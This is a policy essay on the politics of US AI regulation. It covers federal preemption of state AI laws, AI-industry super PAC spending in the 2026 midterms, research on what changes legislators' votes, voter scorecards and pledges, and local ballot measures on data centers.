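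Differences between state laws burden companies more than the number of laws does. Nearly identical documents for three states take little extra work, but fifty definitions of a safety incident, each with its own form and deadline, would take much more, especially for a smaller firm with few lawyers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives preventing such a patchwork as a main reason for the bill.

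But a developer might prefer the patchwork of state laws to a strong federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had passed. A company could reasonably accept those state laws to avoid emergency orders and licensed assessors.

The same finding weakens the case against an override in one respect, because the existing frontier laws are not very demanding. Someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk might gladly trade them for the FRONTIER Act. The larger loss would be states' ability to pass stricter laws if federal officials proved timid.

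### How long a federal law would last

A constitutional amendment and an ordinary federal law can both override the states, but an amendment is far harder to undo. Congress legalized 3.2 percent beer by statute in the spring of 1933, months before the states finished ratifying the repeal of Prohibition.

No sponsor of a serious AI bill is seeking a constitutional amendment, so a later Congress can change any law that passes. That includes the data center halt, whose wording cannot prevent the next Congress from repealing it.

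Repeal is still difficult in practice because it needs both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two thirds of each house. The expiry date therefore matters. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years if Congress did nothing, whereas under the July bill they would regain them only if Congress acted, and the companies could prevent that by blocking any one of these steps.

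An ordinary law suits a fast-changing technology better than a constitutional amendment, because Congress can correct mistakes in it. The FRONTIER Act also requires the under secretary to review the rules for safety frameworks every year. But officials who can strengthen rules without a new vote can usually weaken them too.

### After the midterms

While Congress was stalled, the White House turned to voluntary promises. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), says AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of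 the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These auditors could start work about a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect. But the accord is voluntary, so it cannot override state law, and a company could leave it without violating a statute.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Bills that have not passed by the end of the old Congress expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would start from its own party's plan, with fewer concessions on state laws.

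Trump can veto that plan. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Congress reached the required two-thirds in 1913, when it overrode President Taft's veto of the League-backed Webb–Kenyon Act, but no federal AI bill has shown that much support. Republicans can no longer override the state laws without Democratic votes. Unless the parties agree on a bargain like the one Trahan attempted, those laws will probably stay in force through the end of Trump's term.

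## AI money in the 2026 congressional elections

While Congress argued over who should regulate AI, the industry's investors and critics spent money to influence the next congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation under one national standard, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

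### The two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from very few people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave at least $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's tracker page, *Leading the Future*. The super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who favor data centers.

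Public First copied this arrangement. The former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart lead the nonprofit at its center, Public First Action. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists Public First's three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million, on condition that none of it go to elections. The gift may still help campaigns indirectly, because it could pay for public education and free other donations for election spending. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own. But the donors behind much of the network's election money are not public. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors, sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M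 ready for the midterms* (2026)). Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI.

Both networks announce larger sums than their super PACs report. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, a figure that NOTUS says includes affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Its main super PAC raised about $50 million that year. Citation Needed's tracker lists $80.8 million for the network's super PACs over the whole election cycle, of which they spent $37.6 million directly on supporting or opposing candidates. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, but outsiders cannot check a nonprofit's total the way they can check a super PAC's.

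Adding up the committees' receipts would count some money twice. Transformer's tracker page *Think Big* lists $25 million received by the committee of that name, $24.5 million of it from Leading the Future.

The networks disagree less than their advertising might suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some regulation and want to protect children online. Carson would accept an override of state laws as part of a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future supports the weaker version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul negotiated, though it spent heavily against the legislator who had wanted the stronger version.

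### What the crypto industry had done in 2024

Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake raised a very large sum before the 2024 elections, so that members of Congress knew the money was there. It then spent heavily to defeat a few opponents and helped friendly candidates in both parties. CNBC puts its 2024 spending at $200 million.

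Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost in 2024, and it claimed credit at once. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. CNBC attributes the law to Fairshake's spending. The spending may have helped, but the 2024 elections also gave Republicans the presidency and both houses of Congress, and many Republicans already favored the crypto industry.

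The model requires at least one defeat that other politicians will remember. Leading the Future chose to target Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Bores was running for the Manhattan House seat held by Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after 34 years. Democrats outnumber Republicans in the district by seven to one, so the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, would almost certainly become the next member.

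By mid-February, Think Big had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). Four months later, super PACs had spent about $27 million for and against him.

Bores made AI regulation central to his campaign and presented the attacks as a reason to vote for him. His main rival, Micah Lasher, also an assemblymember, talked about his experience, housing, the cost of living and his opposition to President Trump. The candidates also argued a good deal about Israel, although most of the leading ones largely agreed on it.

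News reports put the spending in support of Bores at anywhere from $11 million to $19 million, mainly because some count only Public First. Nearly all of them put the spending against him at about $8 million, and Transformer's figure is $8.16 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting and opposing him. Subtracting the $8.16 million spent against him leaves about $13 million from Public First, the same figure as in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

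The larger totals include a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who wants AI regulation. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reports about $18 million, including Larsen's money, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports nearly $19 million from three PACs. Stan's figure of $15 million for Public First alone is harder to reconcile with these totals. The $27 million also excludes $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher.

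Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 11 percent. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### Did Bores lose because of his AI law?

Leading the Future had opposed Bores, and he lost. NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election.

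The margin was small enough that the attacks could have decided the race. Bores would have beaten Lasher if just over 2 percent of voters had switched from Lasher to him, close to the share that could have saved Governor Herrick in 1905. Eight million dollars of advertising in one congressional district could plausibly have changed that many votes.

But Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and the attacks may have helped him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thought the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was not neutral, but Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) also says AI spending raised Bores's profile.

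Lasher had other advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, his former boss, had endorsed him, as had Hochul and Bloomberg. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that Lasher was the expected winner.

The result also did little to weaken support for AI laws in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing the RAISE Act's author, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the act and supports a moratorium on data centers.

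This could still reasonably frighten a legislator. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He took Leading the Future's spending as a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without consulting the industry will become a target, and Public First's as an assurance that such a person will get help.

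Leading the Future attacked the law's sponsor and ignored a co-sponsor, so a legislator who favors AI rules may conclude that it is safest to vote for them but let someone else lead. That could matter a good deal, because a complicated bill needs someone willing to work on it for a year or two. Legislators in less prominent races also cannot assume that Public First would spend $13 million to defend them.

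Even so, Leading the Future carried out this threat only once. Citation Needed's page shows that it spent $8.2 million against candidates in the entire cycle, all of it against Bores, and $29.4 million supporting candidates. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had openly criticized AI money, won a race for the Utah state Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

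### How to win 92 percent of your races

In July the networks' records looked impressive. CNBC counted 28 primary candidates backed by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

Such a record means little unless we know how many of the candidates would have won anyway. Rogelberg reports that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. If 26 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning without help, we would expect about 25 of them to win without it.

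Fairshake's record in 2026 makes a good worked example, because White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated its easy races from its hard ones. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that it won all 74 of the races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. (White's count is one race and two wins short of Fairshake's, which hardly affects the comparison.)

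| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All races in White's count | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake could have advertised a win rate of 80 percent even if it had lost every competitive race. It could raise its win rate further by giving small sums to more safe incumbents. Its record looks much worse when measured in dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers.

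An industry can still benefit from spending on candidates who are sure to win, though donors cannot claim to have put them in Congress. A member who receives help may be more willing to take a meeting or listen to objections to a bill, and these members will vote on AI laws whether or not their races were close.

Open primaries in safe districts are a better place to look for an effect of the spending, because turnout is often low and the winner usually gets the seat. In a Texas House race, American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober, a Republican who won the nomination (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Even in these primaries, the effect of the money can be hard to separate from that of other support. When Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for three candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, President Trump had already endorsed two of them (Fox News).

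The tracker's definition of success can also overstate what the donors achieved. Citation Needed's *Elections* normally marks a network's goal as achieved if a candidate it opposed lost. By that test, Bores's loss to Lasher was a success for Leading the Future, whatever Lasher's views on AI.

### The November results

The most widely quoted result of the general election combines crypto and AI super PACs. White reported on November 4 that they had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, spending $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

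The crypto industry accounted for most of those losses. More than $64 million went to the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown ran again and won. The two industries spent roughly $250 million during the cycle, about $170 million of it from crypto.

The AI networks had largely avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and 42 percent of that was spent for or against Bores.

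The table covers the nine called races on White's competitive list that attracted AI money. The figures are White's, except for South Carolina, where Citation Needed has a later total, and they include money spent in the primaries. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, supported by tech workers, that campaigns for stronger rules. You Can Push Back is Larsen's super PAC.

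| Race | AI money | Candidate it favored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
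| Kansas, Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000, and You Can Push Back, $977,000 | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
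| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

About $8.7 million of the $11.2 million spent in these races went to the losing side, more than half of it in Graham's race. Without her race, $3.5 million went to the losing side and $2.5 million to the winning side, which is still a poor result but a less lopsided one.

Public First and its allies did better than Leading the Future, but party is a simpler explanation than AI policy. According to White, Democrats won every race in the table that had a Democratic candidate. In Nebraska, the Republican was running against an independent. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) describes a very strong election for Democrats, about four points better than public information had suggested. The Republican Public First supported in Alabama also lost, even though his district had been redrawn to favor his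 party.

### Data Center Darline

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Building the Future, the committee for candidates who favor data centers, spent its entire $2.5 million on Graham, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*, and American Mission spent most of the rest of the industry's money in the race.

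White puts the total at $4.1 million, Stan at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed at $5.2 million. The figures probably differ because committees were still reporting late spending.

The money may even have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable, though there is no way to tell from the result. Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent very little.

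Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed in safe seats won and will vote on any AI bill, so Public First overstated the result when it called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future had said in July that it aimed to build a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and safe seats serve that aim better than close ones. Still, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

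Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. This would explain why they avoided close races, where voters might punish a candidate for accepting their help. But a network that mainly wanted friendly relations with incumbents would also have preferred safe seats, even if AI were popular.

### Advertising instead of a bloc of voters

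The League openly opposed Herrick over saloons and backed his rival, Pattison. The AI super PACs mostly bought advertising, often about other issues. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* describes ads about immigration, public safety and the cost of living that never mentioned AI.

An advertisement about the cost of living can defeat a candidate as surely as one about AI, but it does not create voters who care about AI. Someone who turned against Bores for an unrelated reason would have no objection if Lasher then voted for a stricter AI law. By contrast, the League's supporters would have noticed if Pattison had defended the saloons, and they could have turned against him at the next election.

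Leading the Future also did not name a candidate it preferred to Bores, whereas the League would have tried to. Both leading candidates in the Manhattan race favored AI regulation, so attacking one was bound to help the other.

Leading the Future's money gives it advantages that the League lacked. It raised $50 million in its first five months, whereas the League took years to cover its own expenses. It can spend that money in any district, and it does not need the public to agree with it. An industry network would have had trouble assembling a bloc of voters like the League's, since 57 percent of voters in a March 2026 poll cited by Rogelberg thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

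More of the public agreed with Public First, but it had no such bloc either. Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue, yet it still ranked 29th of 39. Bores thought his race had shown that AI was now "at the forefront" of politics. His 35 percent of the vote is consistent with that, but many of his voters may have liked him for other reasons or been swayed by the $19 million of advertising in his favor.

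Opponents can also match money more easily than they can match a bloc of committed voters. Critics of Leading the Future set up a rival network within months of its start, while Ohio's brewers took longer to organize against the League. The critics also outspent Leading the Future in its most important race.

The brewers are also a closer comparison because two AI-funded super PACs have been accused of concealment. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that monitors election spending, alleged that Think Big and American Mission paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they were spending their money (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). The main donors are public, however, so the networks are more open than the brewers' front groups were.

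### What one election cannot tell

Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how the same candidates would have fared without it. The networks chose to support many people who were already likely to win, so comparing their candidates with everyone else's would overstate the effect. In close races the comparison can understate it, because a super PAC may spend most where its candidate is in trouble.

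The national swing toward Democrats makes the effect of AI money in 2026 especially hard to measure. The swing could have hidden a benefit to Republicans who lost by less than they would have without that money. There were also too few competitive races to average out the effects of individual candidates and local disputes.

Fairshake's model is mainly meant to influence what legislators do in office, which election returns would not show. A legislator might decide after the Bores race not to introduce an AI bill, or might introduce one because Public First has promised to help. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, but Brown's return to the Senate has given legislators a reason to doubt that such money can end a career.

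## Scorecards, pledges and constituent calls: what moves a legislator's vote

We cannot learn from election returns whether a letter, a phone call or a bad scorecard grade changed a legislator's vote. Roll calls alone are not much better evidence, because campaigners concentrate on legislators they expect to win over, some of whom would have voted the same way anyway. Over the past two decades, political scientists have dealt with this problem by randomly choosing which legislators a campaign contacts, then comparing their behavior with that of the legislators it does not contact.

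### What a few constituents can do

In an early experiment, published in 2009, the communication scholar Daniel Bergan randomly chose which of 120 legislators would get emails about workplace smoking from supporters of a New Hampshire coalition (Magee, *Experiments in Advocacy*, 2020). The coalition had software that could direct the emails to particular legislators. *How to get responses from your legislator* (Bergan, 2023) estimates that the emails raised support for smoke-free workplace bills on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

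The estimate is rough because there were so few legislators. If there were 60 in each group, and about half would have supported the bills without any emails, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 18 points. The effect was probably real, but it could have been much smaller than 20 points.

In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole tested the effect of constituents' phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to get 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and connected anyone willing to help to their legislator's phone line. Bergan (2015) reports that legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

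Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most subjects, so a handful of calls may be enough. This makes the League's 1914 letters to Congress look more impressive, even if there were fewer than a hundred per member.

The calls also seemed to work about equally well in safe and competitive districts. This counts somewhat against the idea that legislators respond to callers because they fear losing their seats, since a legislator who wins by 30 points has little to fear from 22 people. But a sample of 148 legislators is too small to show anything except a large difference between the two kinds of district.

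Perhaps legislators treat calls mainly as information about what their districts want. Butler and Nickerson tested this more directly in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a summer 2008 special session, then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion, though nobody had threatened them.

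A later paper, *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014), seemed to show that the effect was twice as large, because legislators had passed the results on to colleagues. Coppock corrected the paper in 2016 after finding a coding error. The corrected figures do not provide enough evidence that the information spread, but they do not change the original finding.

Sending legislators information is much more effective than offering it. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11 percent looked in one study and 2.3 percent in another, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Legislators in New Mexico received the results without having to ask, and the results concerned an imminent vote.

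### Warning legislators about their reputations

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, came closer to testing a scorecard. Before the November 2012 election, they sent some legislators in nine states three letters warning that a bad rating from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. Others got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of campaign statements, or no letters.

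Among the 1,169 legislators, PolitiFact or a news article questioned the accuracy of statements by 1.3 percent of those who had received the warning (five legislators) and 2.8 percent of those who had not (22). The warned legislators did not appear to speak less often, so they may have been more careful about what they said.

These results depend on very few cases. Nyhan and Reifler used a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the expected direction, and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment also measured the accuracy of what legislators said, not how they voted. A legislator loses nothing by checking a statistic before repeating it, but a vote for an AI bill may anger donors or party leaders.

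### Lobbyists, donors and spending

Professional advocates have been less effective than constituents in experiments. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. One, a disabled veteran who already knew many members, briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about veterans' bills. A legislative staff member gave other legislators the same information. The staff member's briefings raised co-sponsorship of the bills by about 4 percentage points, while the veteran's had no detectable effect.

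In the three other experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed research on student aid or building grants and asked legislators to tweet their support. None of these had a detectable effect either. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan (2020) in which calls from an interest group's staff did not change legislators' votes, though there was some evidence that constituents' calls did.

These bills were nearly finished when the lobbyists made their case. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are drafting a bill or amending it in committee. The history of California's SB 53 supports this. Before the final vote, industry lobbyists got the audit requirement removed, and Encode's staff kept the internal deployment provision in the bill.

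Donors get meetings more easily. In an experiment that the Scholars Strategy Network describes, a group seeking support for an environmental bill asked 191 members of Congress to meet with the group's own members, all of whom had made political donations. The group's emails described them either as local constituents or as local campaign donors. According to Magee, senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when they knew they would meet donors.

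It is less clear whether money changes votes. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* summarizes a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues that found no meaningful relationship between how much lobbyists spent and whether they succeeded. Spending may still matter, because two sides that match each other's spending may each be preventing a defeat. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, also found that contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy, while contacts from constituents seemed to have a substantial one.

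*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) covers 666 roll calls in the US House from 2005 to 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents' wishes when they had received more money from groups that opposed those wishes. The effect was larger when natural disasters or similar events drew attention away from politics. Donors' tendency to give to politicians who already agree with them would not by itself explain why the effect varied with the news.

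AI industry money may therefore have less influence on a well-publicized floor vote than on an amendment that only lobbyists are following. Influence over amendments would still be useful to AI companies, because a few words in a definition can decide which of them a law covers.

### From state bills to a national fight

A member of the New Hampshire House represents roughly 3,500 people, while a member of the U.S. House represents more than 200 times as many and may get over a thousand messages a week. Three emails or 22 calls are therefore unlikely to stand out in a U.S. House office. Bergan expects constituent contacts to have less effect on highly publicized and polarizing issues than they did on the anti-bullying bill.

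The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was such an issue in 1993. Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld, in *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, tracked the positions of members of Congress before the vote and found no evidence that members changed position as opinion in their constituencies shifted. The researchers think interest groups may have been the main influence.

Unlike with trade, many legislators still have no settled opinion on frontier AI, and people are probably easier to persuade before they have taken a side. When Bergan and two colleagues showed local officials an email about the minimum wage, the officials thought less of the writer if they disagreed with the message. Citing a study made them more willing to believe the writer understood the subject. An AI group might therefore do better with 30 informed constituents than with thousands of identical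 emails, although the experiment measured what officials thought of the writer, not how they voted.

Hillier also cites Mahoney's research on how often American lobbyists achieved their aims. The lobbyists reported complete success on 60 percent of narrow issues but only 7 percent of issues affecting the whole system. Some 81 percent of those defending existing policy had at least some success, compared with 41 percent of those seeking change. The figures come from only 65 cases and rely on lobbyists' own accounts.

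Hillier concludes that AI companies have the advantage because they are defending light regulation. That is true when campaigners want new federal duties for developers, but in the fight over preemption, the companies are asking Congress to override existing laws and safety groups are defending the status quo. This may help explain why opponents of an override have won several times since 2025, while nobody has yet obtained a federal safety law.

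### What AI groups have published

Most guides to politicians' positions on AI record what candidates say. The Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) graded the campaign websites of 30 candidates for president, vice president and the Senate. It gave a red light to sites that did not mention AI, yellow to sites that mentioned it without a specific proposal, and green to sites with at least one specific proposal of any kind.

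The Center for AI Policy's *Stoplight Report* (2024) found a clear position on AI on only four of the 30 sites. The group wanted candidates to start talking about AI and said it was not judging their positions. Under its rules, a candidate who promised to abolish every AI law would have earned a green light, so a voter who wanted stricter laws could not have used the grades to choose between two candidates.

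Public First Action's questionnaire for 2026 was more specific. Axios reported that it covered transparency, whistleblower protection, children, jobs, national security and the division of power between Washington and the states. The answers could help the group's affiliated super PACs decide whom to support. Voters would find them harder to use, because a candidate might give the answer the group wanted on four of the six subjects and the opposite on the other two.

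The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, wrote a guide for the 2026 midterms with five questions for voters to ask candidates. The questions cover local communities and data centers, regulation, jobs, companies' liability for harm, and children's use of chatbots. The guide gives examples of green, yellow and red answers but does not grade any named candidate. A green answer shows that the candidate understands the problem, has workable solutions and puts the public interest first. Two voters using these criteria could easily grade the same answer differently.

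ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, publishes the names of lawmakers who support its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The list is closer to a pledge than to a scorecard, since every lawmaker on it has endorsed the same statement.

None of these four projects grades recorded votes. The League could publish a legislator's record on liquor bills, including bills the legislator had hoped to avoid. A politician who prefers not to take a position can ignore a questionnaire or a request to join a list of supporters.

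### Choosing a vote to grade

A scorecard needs a recorded yes-or-no vote, and Congress has provided few useful ones on AI. The Senate voted 99–1 against the ten-year freeze, so that vote doesn't distinguish senators who opposed any override from those who supported a narrower one. The House vote on the budget bill that contained the freeze is no more useful, because members were also voting on taxes and spending. The FRONTIER Act has not reached the floor of either chamber.

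State legislatures offer better material for scorecards. SB 1047 divided the California Assembly, and a few senators voted against the final version of SB 53. A group in California could use these votes to identify some legislators who supported a strict bill and others who opposed even a mild one.

The choice of vote can matter as much as the legislators' opinions. Suppose a legislature has 100 members with the following views on three AI bills.

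| Members | Disclosure of safety plans | Mandatory audits | Pause on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | No | No |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favor | 80 | 50 | 10 |

A group that grades legislators only on the disclosure vote will praise 30 members who oppose audits. If it grades only the vote on a pause, it will give 40 supporters of audits the same grade as members who oppose all regulation. Grading only the audit vote divides the legislature evenly, but it gives the same grade to members who want a pause and members who think audits are enough.

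Averaging the three votes gives each member a score of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The scores rank the members correctly, but the group must still decide which of them to oppose at the next election. The League largely avoided this problem by asking one question, and it treated Governor Herrick as an opponent when he gave it half of what it wanted. An AI group could do the same with audits, but it would have to accept that some of its supporters want less and others want much more.

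A campaign to restrict AI development would also have to keep asking for the same thing long enough for voters to learn what its grades mean. A legislator who earned an A in 2025 for supporting disclosure might oppose audits in 2027 and still advertise the A. Campaigners could revise the test each year, as the technology probably requires, but a legislator could then complain that they had changed the rules after the vote.

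Pledges partly solve the shortage of votes to score, because a group can ask for one before a bill exists. A pledge also has to be worded so that some candidates will refuse to sign it. Almost any politician can promise to support "guardrails", so that promise tells voters about as little as a 99–1 vote. Fewer would promise to oppose any federal bill that cancels state audit requirements, and anyone could check later whether those who signed had kept their promise.

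A pledge also helps campaigners choose whom to elect, which may matter more than frightening those already in office. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' referendum votes on the same laws. The results generally suggested that voters choose legislators who already share their views, with little evidence that the prospect of re-election makes legislators follow their constituents.

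This is a problem for pressure politics in general. The League's threats may still have worked, because it had unusually committed voters and told legislators exactly which votes would lose them support. But if Matsusaka is right about ordinary issues, an AI group might gain more from questioning candidates before an open primary than from grading the winners two years later.

### Favoring limits and voting on them

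Voters also have to act on the grades, and there is some reason to think they might. *Lobbying and Democracy* cites research by Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki (2022), which found that most people with an opinion on an issue know roughly how their representative voted on it. People also tended to approve of representatives they believed they agreed with. On many issues, voters can guess a representative's vote from the party label. That is harder with AI because both parties are divided, so voters could learn more from a scorecard on AI than from one on a familiar partisan issue.

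But legislators can also change voters' minds. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators send constituents letters stating positions that many recipients opposed. The letters moved constituents' opinions toward the legislator's. A representative with a poor grade on AI might therefore limit the damage by writing to constituents to explain the vote, at least among those who had not thought much about the subject.

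Many people want AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports two polls of likely voters, one of 2,830 people in ten toss-up House districts and the other of 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In each poll, 81 percent preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8 percent in the House districts and 6 percent in the Senate states preferred no regulation. The institute campaigns for government oversight, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a pause, so support for any particular bill would probably be lower.

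Far fewer people seem to consider AI their top issue than support guardrails on it. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, which suggests that most supporters care more about many other things.

Even a small number of voters who put AI first could decide a close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and 81 percent of them, or 243,000, favor guardrails. If one in fifty of those would cross party lines over AI, that is 4,860 people. About half might already support the candidate with the better position, leaving 2,430 who could switch. Since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, they could overturn a lead of just under 4,860 votes, or about 1.6 percentage points.

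Pollsters can't tell from an issue's average ranking whether such a bloc exists, because a few thousand committed people in a district would hardly affect it. They would learn more by asking supporters of AI rules whether they would vote for the other party's candidate if their own party's opposed those rules. Some would say yes but still vote for their usual party. The League had better evidence of commitment, since many of its supporters had signed cards promising regular payments.

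## Local votes on data centers in 2026

When a data center measure is on the ballot, voters can oppose data centers without voting for another party's candidates. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose the more restrictive option in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). These votes are the closest current equivalent to local option, which let towns and counties vote on whether to allow saloons.

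### What voters decided

The table sorts the measures by what they would have done, using Bonatesta's figures.

| Question on the ballot | Measures | Where | Voters' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio (3) | Yes |
| Ban only large ones, or ban them with narrow exceptions | 12 | Kansas (3), Maine, Ohio (8) | Yes |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Yes |
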